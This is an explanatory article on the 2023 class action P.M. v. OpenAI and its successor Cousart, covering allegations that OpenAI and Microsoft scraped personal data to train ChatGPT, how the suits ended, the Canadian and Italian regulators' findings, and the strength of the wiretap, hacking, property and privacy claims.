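# P.M. v. OpenAI: the 2023 class action over personal data used to train ChatGPT

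## Who sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and how did the case end?

On 28 June 2023, sixteen people identified only by their initials sued OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, in the federal district court in San Francisco. The Clarkson Law Firm filed the case, *P.M. v. OpenAI*, for them. They accused the companies of copying personal data from across the web, and of collecting more from users of their products, to train generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound), including ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. They asked for money and a temporary freeze on commercial use of the technology. In an alert to clients that summer, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) called the case the first significant US class action to claim that generative AI tools violate consumers' privacy.

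The plaintiffs withdrew the suit after eleven weeks. A second suit with much the same text, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, lasted until May 2024, when a judge dismissed it because of how the lawyers had written it. He did not decide whether the companies had broken any law.

### The parties and their lawyers

Clarkson is a California law firm with offices in Malibu, San Francisco and New York that brings class actions for consumers. Its announcement of the suit, *Class Action Challenges OpenAI on Privacy*, describes it as a public interest firm, but it is not a charity. Firms of this type usually charge clients nothing at the start and take their pay from a settlement or an award.

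Little is public about the sixteen plaintiffs. The cover of Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) lists them by initials, from P.M. to R.R. At least one sued under Illinois law and at least one under New York law. The firm said it was suing on behalf of adults and minors, whether or not they had used ChatGPT.

American courts normally expect people who sue to give their names, so the lawyers asked for an exception in the first footnote of the complaint. They wrote that their clients wanted to avoid intrusive scrutiny and a possibly dangerous backlash, and that plaintiffs in other suits against the same companies had received violent threats, including death threats. As evidence they cited a March 2023 news report about people who were suing GitHub and OpenAI. K&L Gates' *Recent Trends in Generative Artificial Intelligence Litigation in the United States* (2023) describes the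 case behind that report, *Doe v. GitHub*, a November 2022 case in which anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the use of their code to train Copilot, a coding assistant. Clarkson's lawyers did not write in the footnote that anyone had threatened their own sixteen clients, and they offered to file a formal motion for anonymity if the court required one.

The plaintiffs sued Microsoft and six OpenAI entities. The OpenAI entities were the nonprofit at the top (OpenAI Incorporated), the commercial partnership below it (OpenAI LP), the company that managed the partnership, and three entities connected with OpenAI's startup investment fund. The case against Microsoft went beyond its role as an investor, because it had also built OpenAI's technology into its own products, and the plaintiffs accused it of intercepting what people typed into ChatGPT. The complaint also listed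 twenty "Does", placeholders for defendants whose names the plaintiffs hoped to learn later.

### What a complaint is

A complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit. It sets out what the plaintiffs believe the defendants did, which laws they think this broke, and what they want the court to do about it. The court accepts the filing without testing these statements. If the suit survives the early stages, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge or jury finds the facts only after that. Neither *P.M.* nor *Cousart* produced a finding of fact, so the complaints' statements about OpenAI and Microsoft remain allegations. Some of them are true, but establishing that requires other evidence.

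On the first page of argument, Clarkson Law Firm wrote that the plaintiffs had personal knowledge of themselves and their own acts. They alleged everything else on "information and belief", based on their attorneys' investigation. That is the standard legal phrase for things a party thinks are true but has not seen first-hand.

The suit was also a *proposed* class action. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a large group in the same position, and the result binds the whole group. This matters for privacy claims because one person's loss from the copying of some old forum posts may be too small to cover a lawyer's fees, while the combined losses of millions of people may be enormous. Before the plaintiffs can represent the group, a judge must certify it as a class, which requires finding that its members' claims have enough in common and that these plaintiffs can represent it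 fairly. The sixteen plaintiffs proposed several overlapping classes, together covering nearly everyone in the United States whose information the companies had used without permission. No judge certified a class in *P.M.* or *Cousart*, so neither set of plaintiffs ever had the legal authority to represent those millions of people.

### From P.M. to Cousart

The 157-page P.M. complaint contained fifteen legal claims. The court assigned the case to Judge Trina L. Thompson. According to the same K&L Gates overview, Clarkson filed a similar suit against Google two weeks later, on 11 July.

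On 5 September 2023, another firm, Morgan & Morgan, sued the same seven companies in the same court on behalf of two people, A.T. and J.H. The cover of the large personal-injury firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) lists three of its own lawyers and nobody from Clarkson, but the text is largely Clarkson's. Both complaints begin with the same quotation from Stephen Hawking, and the footnote requesting anonymity is the same word for word. Another footnote in the Morgan & Morgan complaint says a web page was last visited on 27 June 2023, which was one day before Clarkson filed and ten weeks before Morgan & Morgan did.

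The new complaint was 121 pages long and had eleven counts, each with a counterpart among Clarkson's fifteen. It left out three claims under Illinois law and a claim that the companies had failed to warn the public of their products' dangers. It also left out a separate chapter on children. Two days after the filing, the privacy professionals' association IAPP told its members in *Lawsuit accuses AI tech companies of illegal data scraping* (2023) that the suit was similar to the one from June.

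Ten days after Morgan & Morgan filed, the *P.M.* plaintiffs withdrew their own case. The court docketed the withdrawal on 15 September 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *First OpenAI Web-Scraping Class Action Voluntarily Dismissed* (2023), and the sixteen plaintiffs reserved the right to file again. The Verge's *A lawsuit alleging privacy violations by OpenAI was dismissed* described it as a dismissal without prejudice, which means the plaintiffs kept their claims. "Dismissed" here means that the plaintiffs ended the case themselves, not that a judge threw it out. Federal procedure lets a plaintiff do this early in a case without asking the judge. Because no class had been certified, the withdrawal did not affect anyone else's rights.

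The Verge reported no reason for the withdrawal. By mid-September, two nearly identical suits against the same companies were pending in the same courthouse, and Clarkson later served as counsel in the one that continued. It therefore seems likely that the two firms decided to work together on a single case, though neither firm is known to have announced this.

Apparently no court ruled on the P.M. complaint in those eleven weeks. The case page at the legal news service Law360, *P.M. et al v. OpenAI LP et al*, lists two articles, one on the filing and one on the withdrawal, and press coverage shows no sign of a decision by Judge Thompson on any of the fifteen counts.

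The A.T. suit continued under a new name, *Cousart v. OpenAI*. Clarkson joined the case, and Blake Brittain's Reuters report the following spring, *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now* (2024), named Clarkson and Morgan & Morgan as the firms behind it. The lawyers also replaced the 121-page complaint with an amended one of 204 pages, 47 pages longer than the original P.M. complaint.

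Reporters described the people now suing in different ways. Brittain called the case a consumer lawsuit, while Hughes (2024), in *OpenAI gets dismissal of privacy lawsuit filed by software engineers*, identified the plaintiffs as software engineers. The two descriptions are compatible, since a software engineer can sue as a consumer, but the few named plaintiffs in a class action may not be typical of the public they hope to represent.

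### The order of 24 May 2024

OpenAI and Microsoft denied the claims and moved to dismiss the amended complaint. To decide such a motion, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and considers whether the defendants would then have broken the law. The judge has to be able to find the relevant facts, so federal rules require plaintiffs to give a short and plain statement of their claim.

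Judge Vince Chhabria granted the motions on 24 May 2024 in a two-page order. According to Brittain's report, he found the complaint too long and so full of "unnecessary and distracting allegations" that it was nearly impossible to work out whether the legal claims were adequate. He noted, for example, that the lawyers had spent more than three pages on copyright, although they were not suing over it. He also complained of rhetoric and of policy grievances that a federal court cannot settle, and reminded the plaintiffs that they had come to "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". He did allow that AI might well raise "grave concerns for society".

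The judge therefore did not rule on the claims themselves, including whether copying a public web page can invade the privacy of a person who appears on it, whether the companies' handling of users' messages could count as wiretapping, and whether personal data is the kind of property that someone can steal. He gave the plaintiffs leave to amend, which allowed them to file a better complaint. Mealey's, in *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder* (2024), and other legal news services correctly reported the order as a win for the companies, though they won only because of how the complaint was drafted.

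Chhabria's order also covered only the Cousart complaint, so it was not a judgment on the sixteen plaintiffs' case in *P.M.* Still, much of what annoyed him probably goes back to the P.M. complaint of June 2023. Its contents pages list a chapter of about nineteen pages on the risks of AI, with headings on malware and autonomous weapons, and Morgan & Morgan kept almost all of that chapter in September. Copyright also caused confusion from the beginning. Law360 summarised *P.M.* as a suit over "the copyrights and privacy" of internet users, although none of the fifteen counts is a copyright claim.

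The lawyers had some warning from K&L Gates, which published an overview of the first generative AI suits on 5 September 2023, the day Morgan & Morgan filed. The overview observed that courts had been sceptical of plaintiffs' talk about the end of the world and wanted more specific facts than these early complaints supplied. Judge Thompson might have been more patient with the P.M. complaint than Chhabria was with its successor, but the lawyers had eight months after the overview appeared to trim the text, and they made it longer.

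The order had some influence on a similar case. On 6 June 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over the data behind Google's chatbot, also leaving the plaintiffs free to amend their complaint. Konnath (2024), in *Google Gets Tweaked AI Data-Scraping Complaint Axed*, reported that the judge cited the ruling for Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Whether the plaintiffs came back

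Ryan Clarkson, the firm's managing partner, told Reuters on the day of the order, "Our clients are on the right side of this," and promised an amended complaint with the "precision and brevity" the judge had asked for.

The plaintiffs seem never to have filed this complaint. Mealey's reported in *Plaintiffs Won't Amend Privacy Action Involving ChatGPT After Dismissal* that they had decided against it. The one apparent piece of evidence to the contrary is an undated report by the regulatory news service MLex, *Microsoft, OpenAI hit with amended complaint in US litigation*, but it fits the 204-page amended complaint that Chhabria dismissed at least as well as a new one. A defence lawyer's biography on the class-action blog Inside Class Actions also counts the scraping suit against Microsoft and OpenAI among the cases she defeated, citing a list of the top verdicts of 2024. She has every reason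 to describe the outcome as a win, but she could hardly have done so if the suit had still been running.

*Cousart* probably ended in 2024, when the plaintiffs let the dismissal stand. The press coverage does not establish when the court closed the file, whether it entered a formal final judgment, or why the plaintiffs changed their minds after Clarkson's statement. Their decision is a little puzzling, because they could have resolved Chhabria's objection by editing the complaint. Their lawyers may have doubted that the claims would survive once a judge could read them clearly, or thought that continuing against two such wealthy opponents would cost too much.

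## What did the complaint say the companies did with people's data, and what has been confirmed?

According to the complaint, the companies copied data from the web before ChatGPT's release, including data about people who have never used an AI product. After the release, they collected data from users, including users of other companies' products with ChatGPT built in.

The core of both accusations has been confirmed. OpenAI told Canada's privacy regulators that it trained its early ChatGPT models on scraped web pages and on some users' chats, and in May 2026 the regulators concluded that it had lacked valid consent for most of this. Several of the complaint's more striking details have weaker support, and a few appear to be wrong.

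### Scraping before ChatGPT's release

Scraping means using programs to visit web pages and store copies of what is on them. Clarkson Law Firm alleged that OpenAI had secretly scraped "300 billion words", although there is a legal market for personal data, where buyers normally need consent and pay for the data. The firm named five collections of training data: Common Crawl, WebText2, two sets of books called Books1 and Books2, and Wikipedia.

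OpenAI built the WebText2 collection itself by gathering links from posts with at least three upvotes on the discussion site Reddit and copying the text of the linked pages. The lawyers pointed out that popular Reddit links often lead to YouTube, Facebook or Instagram, where people post about themselves. They also alleged that OpenAI took the Reddit conversations themselves, though one paragraph earlier they had described WebText2 as only the text of the linked pages.

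Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has copied much of the public web since 2008 and gives the copies away. Its archive holds more than 250 billion pages, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Clarkson's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit meant the archive for research and education. They alleged, on "information and belief", that Common Crawl had not agreed to OpenAI's commercial use of it. They added that Common Crawl could not have consented for the people described on those pages.

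The lawyers took most of this from articles. The 300 billion figure and a separate figure of 570 gigabytes came from two pieces that the academic Uri Gal published in February 2023. The list of datasets came from a post on Medium, and the statement that ChatGPT had "effectively scraped the entire internet" came from an investment article about Google's shares. OpenAI had published a better source itself, although some reliance on the press is normal before the two sides exchange documents.

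That source is OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. OpenAI developed the first version of ChatGPT from GPT-3, and the paper lists the same five datasets as the complaint. However, its figure of 300 billion is a count of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the figure is equivalent to roughly 225 billion words. It is also the amount of text the model processed during training, not the amount OpenAI had collected. The five datasets held about 500 billion tokens, including 410 billion from Common Crawl and 19 billion from WebText2, but OpenAI drew 22% of the training text from WebText2. The 570 gigabytes was the size of the Common Crawl portion after filtering, not of the whole training set.

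These mistakes hardly hurt the plaintiffs' case, because the figure of 300 billion words is probably far too low for the models that ran ChatGPT. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ran to trillions of words, more than 99% of it from publicly accessible sources. It confirmed Common Crawl and Wikipedia as sources but has not disclosed the exact size of the datasets. The claim about the entire internet is wrong even by the complaint's own numbers, since the lawyers put Common Crawl alone at nearly a trillion words.

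The lawyers' most disturbing example concerns Lapine, a digital artist in San Francisco. She used the online search tool Have I Been Trained and found photographs of her body taken during treatment for a rare genetic condition. The lawyers wrote that the pictures had ended up in Common Crawl. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely similar case, in which someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images derived from Common Crawl. When the person asked for the records to be removed, one of the collection's developers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. If this is the same case, as seems likely, it shows how a private medical file can get into training data, but it does not show that one got into OpenAI's. The models known to have used LAION-5B include Stable Diffusion,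 Midjourney and Google's Imagen, and the lawyers offered no evidence that OpenAI had trained anything on Lapine's photographs.

### An audit of a similar dataset

Hong and colleagues' own research is better evidence of how much personal data a web scrape contains. They audited DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images that other researchers released in April 2023. Its creators had extracted image links from Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, downloaded the images, and removed duplicates and material that their filters flagged as toxic. They also ran a face-detection program so that faces would be blurred by default when anyone downloaded the set.

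The auditors looked for personal information that remained after this cleaning and found credit card and passport numbers. They estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés and that the blurring tool had missed at least 100 million images of real faces. Even if these estimates were several times too high, the amount of personal data would be very large.

Hong and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's data, and they could not establish whether any commercial model had used CommonPool. The audit's numbers do not apply to GPT-3, which was trained on text that OpenAI filtered in its own way. The comparison is still useful because the two datasets share a source. CommonPool's creators deliberately tried to protect privacy and still missed a great deal, whereas the Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had no specific measures for detecting and masking private identifying details in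 the web data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Collection from users

The complaint also listed sixteen kinds of user data that OpenAI allegedly collected, including names, payment details, chat logs, cookies, keystrokes and location. The lawyers cited OpenAI's privacy policy for this list, so the company was open about collecting at least some of it. They also alleged that OpenAI had used all of it as training data, down to "every click, entry, question".

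The Canadian investigation supports a narrower version. OpenAI told the regulators that it trained on what people typed into ChatGPT, the answers they received, the files and images they uploaded, and their feedback. It did not list location. Quebec's regulator refers in one passage to users' "keystrokes", but in context this seems to mean the messages people typed. OpenAI also said that it used only a small subset of chats, separated them from users' accounts, and filtered them to remove personal identifiers. The regulators noted that the filter left in opinions and personal characteristics, which can reveal someone's health or sexual orientation.

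In spring 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would not train on customers' data. The plaintiffs' lawyers correctly noted that, under the terms of use, this applied only to data sent through the API, the interface that other companies' products use to access the model. OpenAI could still train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and by default it did.

To opt out, users at first had to contact OpenAI's support service. The company added an online form in February 2023 and a setting in April, but until April 2024 anyone who used the setting also lost their chat history. The regulators called this a "deceptive design pattern". By October 2023 only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out, probably more because few knew about the option than because they were happy with the arrangement.

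The allegations about other companies' products are the least tested. The complaint listed locations and images from Snapchat, financial information from Stripe, musical tastes from Spotify, workplace conversations from Slack and Microsoft Teams, and health information from the patient portal MyChart. Its footnotes cite news stories, a Slack customer story and several Reddit threads. These are reasonable evidence that companies were connecting their products to OpenAI's models, but poor evidence of what data OpenAI received or kept, or whether it trained on any of it. The Canadian regulators did not investigate how API customers used the technology.

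### P.M. and K.S.

Plaintiff P.M. lives in California and works as a director of information technology and software engineering. He started using ChatGPT in early 2023, but most of his complaint is about what he had put online before 2021. He had been on Twitter since about 2011 and had posted pictures of his children on Instagram. He had exchanged messages with prospective partners on OkCupid and Tinder years earlier, and had used his health insurer's web portal for over a decade. He had spent five years answering technical questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, in what the lawyers called "sporadic sprints" to collect points on the site.

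P.M. alleged that OpenAI had taken his data from all these services. His case was stronger for material he had published deliberately than for material most people would call private. Stack Overflow is open to anyone, and the Canadian regulators thought the training data probably included information from discussion forums, so OpenAI may well have copied his answers. Dating messages and insurance records normally require a login, and OpenAI told the regulators that it does not get around paywalls or account protection. The lawyers did not produce a dataset entry or a ChatGPT answer containing any of P.M.'s data.

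P.M. mainly feared that OpenAI had built his expertise into products that could "someday result in professional obsolescence" for software engineers. This is a serious complaint, but it does not fit well in a privacy suit, because it would be just as serious if he had written every answer anonymously.

K.S., a six-year-old in Florida, began using ChatGPT in January 2023, mostly by speaking into the microphone, to ask questions and generate art. ChatGPT produced only text at the time, and OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, was a separate product, so he may have used both. His guardian had not read OpenAI's terms or privacy policy before he started.

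His situation raises a different problem from P.M.'s. An adult who clicks through a notice has arguably agreed to something, but a six-year-old cannot meaningfully consent and may be able to use the microphone before he can read the notice.

### The allegations about children

In the complaint's chapter on children, the lawyers argued that OpenAI's age checks were weak, that it collected children's data without verified parental consent, and that ChatGPT was unsuitable for children. They also claimed that the companies had deprived children of the economic value of their data. This follows from their general argument that personal information has a market price, so taking it without payment causes a loss, even to a child who had no plans to sell it.

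Canada's regulators confirmed part of this. OpenAI told them that it did not screen out social media or websites aimed at children when it assembled its training data. The regulators concluded that the data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "necessarily included" information relating to children, some of it posted by other people. This supports the plaintiffs' claims about scraping, but it does not establish how many young children used ChatGPT or whether OpenAI trained on conversations like K.S.'s.

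### What the Canadian regulators decided

Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation in April 2023, two months before the *P.M.* suit, and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined in May. They questioned OpenAI's staff, tested ChatGPT and reviewed long written submissions, but OpenAI refused to let them inspect its systems. Their account of the training data therefore depends largely on what the company told them. They inferred from the kinds of websites OpenAI included that the data contained medical, financial and political information, which is a strong inference given the amount of text and the limited filtering.

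OpenAI argued that any personal information in the data was incidental, that models need to be trained on how people really write, and that it could not contact everyone concerned. It also compared itself with search engines, citing an Alberta court's view that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts. The regulators accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose and that OpenAI did not exclusively target personal information. But they replied that a search engine leads readers to a page, while ChatGPT writes new text. They added that people who posted years earlier could not have expected a technology they had never heard of. Some of the information had also been posted by someone other than the person it was about. The regulators found that the scraping for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was too broad and lacked valid consent.

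The four Canadian regulators were more lenient about users' chats, all accepting that some use of them for training was necessary and proportionate. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators still held that OpenAI should have asked for express consent. Quebec's regulator considered the notices to account holders adequate, but objected that people using the free version without an account saw the notice only after sending their first message, and that training was on by default.

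They also disagreed about whether OpenAI has since fixed the problem. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, the federal regulator considers the complaint conditionally resolved, British Columbia and Alberta consider it unresolved, and Quebec considers it unresolved on consent but conditionally resolved on several other issues. The federal decision relies heavily on a new tool that masks private individuals' details before training. In OpenAI's own tests, the tool caught 98 to 99% of the personal information in a standard benchmark after some fine-tuning. British Columbia and Alberta have stricter rules on implied consent, which better filtering cannot satisfy.

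No court challenge has been reported, so the findings appear to stand. OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the regulators recorded that it still held the datasets from before ChatGPT's launch and continued to train on them.

### What happened to the Italian decision

Italy's regulator, the Garante, reached a similar conclusion earlier, but its decision is no longer in force. It began its inquiry after press reports of a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). It fined OpenAI €15 million. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported the regulator's finding that the company had used people's data for training "without having an adequate legal basis". The Garante also objected to the lack of age verification, as the *P.M.* plaintiffs had.

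OpenAI challenged the decision in court, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) heard the case on 18 March 2026 and annulled it. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judges considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which concerned jurisdiction. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), an earlier and less detailed analysis published on 19 March, seems to be mistaken in describing the ruling as overturning the decision's substance.

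Under EU privacy law, a company with a base in one member state normally answers to that country's regulator for its conduct across the union. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, nine months before the Garante issued its fine. The court held that the Garante should have handed over the whole case at that point, including the parts about earlier conduct. The Irish regulator is now presumably responsible for deciding whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training data.

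## Which laws did the complaint rely on, and how strong were its claims?

The Canadian and Italian regulators applied general privacy laws. In 2023 the United States had no such federal law, and California's consumer privacy act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. Clarkson Law Firm therefore based its fifteen claims on older laws on wiretapping, hacking, theft and unfair business practices, and on the privacy rights that California recognises.

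The claims of ChatGPT users were generally stronger than those of people whose data OpenAI had only copied from the web. Users could rely on well-developed law on intercepted messages, although their lawyers had little evidence of the interception they described. Everyone else's case depended mostly on persuading a judge that people can own, or keep private, something anyone can read online. Judge Chhabria dismissed *Cousart* without deciding these questions, but rulings in similar cases suggest that many of the claims would have failed.

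### The fifteen counts and the proposed classes

| Theory | Counts | Brought for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wiretapping | 1 (ECPA), 3 (CIPA) | ChatGPT, API and Microsoft users |
| Unauthorised computer access | 2 (CFAA) | All plaintiffs |
| Unfair or deceptive business practices | 4 (UCL), 6 and 7 (Illinois), 15 (New York) | All plaintiffs for the UCL; state residents for the rest |
| Privacy | 9 (California constitution), 10 (intrusion upon seclusion) | All plaintiffs |
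| Property and profits | 11 (receiving stolen property), 12 (conversion), 13 (unjust enrichment) | All plaintiffs |
| Biometric data | 5 (Illinois) | Illinois residents |
| Carelessness and dangerous products | 8 (negligence), 14 (failure to warn) | All plaintiffs |

The lawyers proposed six nationwide classes, with subclasses for California, New York and Illinois. The broadest, the Non-User Class, covered everyone in the United States whose personal information the companies had collected or used without consent, including ChatGPT users, despite its name. Three user classes covered people who had used ChatGPT itself, Microsoft products with ChatGPT built in, or other companies' products that included it. A fifth class was for users aged 16 or younger. The "ChatGPT Plus User Class" covered anyone who had used the website or mobile app, although ChatGPT Plus is the name of the paid subscription.

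All six class definitions depended on a lack of consent, which was one of the main issues the court would have had to decide. Judges tend to dislike such definitions because nobody can tell who is in the class until the case is over. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the companies' records and people's own statements would identify the members. This is plausible for account holders, but much less so for someone whose name appears in an old forum post.

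The lawyers brought the wiretap counts only for the three main user classes. Their definitions include the word "intercepted", which the Non-User Class definition lacks. The drafting was not entirely consistent, since the list of legal questions for the non-users also includes both wiretap laws, and the federal count names Reddit and Twitter as communication services. But the lawyers never explained how copying a finished web page could intercept a message.

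### Wiretapping

ECPA forbids intentionally intercepting the contents of an electronic communication. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, this means acquiring a message in transit, not copying it later from storage. CIPA forbids reading a message in transit without the consent of all parties, or helping someone else do so.

A company that takes part in a conversation is not normally eavesdropping on it. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI is the recipient, so the lawyers had to argue that an outsider was listening in. They alleged that Microsoft tapped conversations on ChatGPT with OpenAI's help, that OpenAI tapped Microsoft products such as Teams and Outlook, and that both companies tapped other companies' products, such as Snapchat and Stripe.

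Under federal wiretap law, one party's consent is usually enough to make an interception lawful. OpenAI could consent to Microsoft's access, and Snapchat to OpenAI's, without the user's knowledge. This defence fails if the purpose of the interception was to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong), and the plaintiffs alleged that the companies had meant to intrude on users' privacy. That argument is nearly circular, because courts usually look for a wrongful purpose separate from the interception, and the obvious purpose here was to build and sell a product. The plaintiffs' best reply was that training a model on the messages was a separate wrong. Some judges in Northern California have accepted similar arguments about the later misuse of data.

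CIPA is harder on defendants because it requires everyone's consent. The main dispute is whether a supplier like OpenAI is an outsider or just a tool of the company using it, like a tape recorder. The plaintiffs' lawyers cited *Graham v. Noom* (2021), but the judge in that case took the tape-recorder view and ruled for the defendants. They also cited *Revitch v. New Moosejaw* (2019), a decision by Judge Chhabria that was more helpful to their case.

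A later ruling, *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), gave their theory some support. Judge Rita Lin let a CIPA suit proceed over Google software that transcribed customer-service calls for companies such as Verizon. She reasoned that Google could be an outsider if it was able to use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models, whether or not it had done so. Under that test, OpenAI's policy of not training on API data might not be a complete defence.

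The plaintiffs' factual allegations were still a problem. They claimed that the API sent the companies a recording of every keystroke and mouse click. Normally, the other company's software composes a request to the API, and OpenAI receives what is in that request. The allegation fits tracking code better, but plaintiffs need to provide details even in tracking-code cases. According to Inside Class Actions' *Court Tosses Google Pixel Wiretap Complaint* (2024), Chhabria dismissed a suit by twelve people who said Google had wiretapped their healthcare providers' websites, because they had not alleged how the code was configured or that Google intended to collect health data. The P.M. complaint lacks much the same details about Snapchat and Stripe.

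### Unauthorised access to computers

The CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law, applies to people who access a computer "without authorization" or go beyond the access they have, and it allows some victims to sue. The lawyers brought this count for all plaintiffs, but it concerned the plaintiffs' own laptops and phones, which the companies had allegedly accessed through ChatGPT software in websites and apps. Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI*, a case summary from a research project on AI training data, also treats this as a claim about the same collection of user data as the wiretap counts. The count probably could not help someone who had never used any of these products.

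Rewriting the count to cover scraping would not have helped much. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money, because he was entitled to access the database even though he misused it. The majority compared the test to whether a gate is up or down.

The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), where a data company had kept copying public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The judges concluded that the ban on access "without authorization" probably does not apply to pages open to everyone, because nothing blocks access to them. The ruling was preliminary, and hiQ later lost to LinkedIn for breaching LinkedIn's user agreement, so scraping can still be unlawful for other reasons. The reasoning also does not cover a scraper that gets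 past a password, but the plaintiffs had no evidence that OpenAI had done this.

They also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The lawyers alleged that millions of people's private information had lost value, "easily aggregating" to that amount. But the statute defines loss as costs such as those of investigating a break-in, repairing a system or dealing with an interruption of service. The Ninth Circuit had already held in *Andrews v. Sirius XM* (2019) that the lost value of personal information does not qualify, and the lawyers did not address that decision. Their sentence about the loss also seems unfinished, since it refers to "both" losses but lists only an item "(i)". This was probably the weakest of the main counts.

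The *hiQ* judges suggested that people harmed by scraping might have other claims, including conversion, unjust enrichment and breach of privacy. The non-user plaintiffs in *P.M.* relied on all three.

### Personal data as property

Conversion is roughly the civil version of theft. The lawyers also brought claims for receiving stolen property, for which California law allows triple damages, and for the profits the companies had unjustly earned.

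The plaintiffs argued that people have a property interest in their personal information, including the right to sell it and to exclude others from it. They cited estimates that a single internet user's information is worth $15 to $40 or more, and that an online identity sells for $1,200 on the dark web. They also noted that Facebook had offered to pay users for voice recordings. They argued that OpenAI had taken such data without paying, and so owed the owners either the value of the data or a share of its profits.

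Two earlier cases supported this. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2021), a judge in the Northern District of California allowed Chrome users to sue over data that Google had allegedly collected despite promising not to, and rejected Google's argument that the data was not property. In *In re Facebook Internet Tracking* (2020), the Ninth Circuit allowed people to sue Facebook for tracking them around the web after they had logged out. The court held that California law gives people a stake in profits unjustly earned from their data, even if they never planned to sell the data and it lost no value. That holding is a good answer to the objection that P.M. lost nothing when OpenAI copied his forum posts, at least on whether he could sue.

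But both cases were about browsing that people could reasonably think was private, and both rulings came before any trial. Neither established that someone owns a public forum post in this sense. The Ninth Circuit's test for intangible property comes from *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a case about a stolen domain name. It requires, among other things, that the property can be exclusively controlled and that the owner has a legitimate claim to that control. P.M. would have struggled to show this for answers he had posted publicly.

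Copyright was a further difficulty because people usually own the copyright in what they write, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that amount to the same right to stop copying. Judge William Alsup dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against the scraping company Bright Data partly for this reason in May 2024. The P.M. plaintiffs could have replied that nobody has a copyright in a fact about themselves, such as a diagnosis, but it is also hard to call such a fact property. Unjust enrichment was the more promising claim because it depended less on ownership, though the plaintiffs still had to show that the companies had done something wrong.

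### Privacy in public posts

Of the two privacy counts, intrusion upon seclusion requires an intentional intrusion into someone's private affairs that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, while a claim under California's constitution requires a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious breach of social norms. The obvious objection to both counts for non-users is that the posts they made publicly were not private.

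The lawyers replied that posts can be public and still obscure. People expect strangers to ignore or forget most of what they put online, because collecting all of it would take too much effort. Scraping removes that effort. Putting scattered facts together can also reveal something new. The lawyers cited researchers who analysed public tweets to identify users with mental health problems. They added that because OpenAI scraped in secret, people had no chance to make their posts private first.

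This explains well why scraping bothers people, and it resembles the Canadian regulators' later reasoning about what people could expect. But it was thin as a legal argument, relying almost entirely on law-review articles, especially Geoffrey Xiao's *Bad Bots* (2021). The lawyers could have cited *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), in which the Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in a compiled criminal record even though the separate entries were public, though that case was about which records the government must release. In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit saw little evidence that people who make their LinkedIn profiles public expect the information to stay private.

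The argument about combining facts is also strongest against a company that builds a profile of each person. The lawyers claimed that OpenAI could create a "digital clone of each internet user", but they did not show that it had ever combined one person's posts. Their case was stronger for information that someone else had posted or leaked, because the person it described had never chosen to make it public.

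### Clearview AI and the data-broker claim

The plaintiffs' lawyers, Clarkson Law Firm, compared OpenAI with Clearview AI, a company that copied billions of photos from the web to build a facial recognition tool and sold access to the police and others. Vermont's attorney general sued Clearview in 2020, other plaintiffs sued it in California, and it eventually registered as a data broker in both states. The firm argued that OpenAI had the same business model because it scraped the web in secret, used the data to build an AI product, and sold access.

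The comparison with Clearview works fairly well for data collection but less well for the product. Clearview's tool is meant to identify people in photos that customers upload, whereas ChatGPT's users mostly want something else, even if its answers sometimes contain facts about real people. Much of Clearview's legal trouble in the United States also came from Illinois's biometric law, which covers face scans but not ordinary text.

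California requires data brokers to register with the state and explain how people can opt out. A data broker is a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of people it has no direct relationship with. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had never registered. They argued that selling includes making data available for payment, and that OpenAI did this by putting the data into ChatGPT. OpenAI could answer that its customers pay to use a model and do not receive the records used to train it.

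It could also point to the definition of personal information in California's consumer privacy act, which the data-broker law uses as well. The lawyers quoted the first part of this definition but not the part that excludes publicly available information. The exclusion has limits, such as for information someone shares with a restricted audience, but it probably covers much of what OpenAI scraped.

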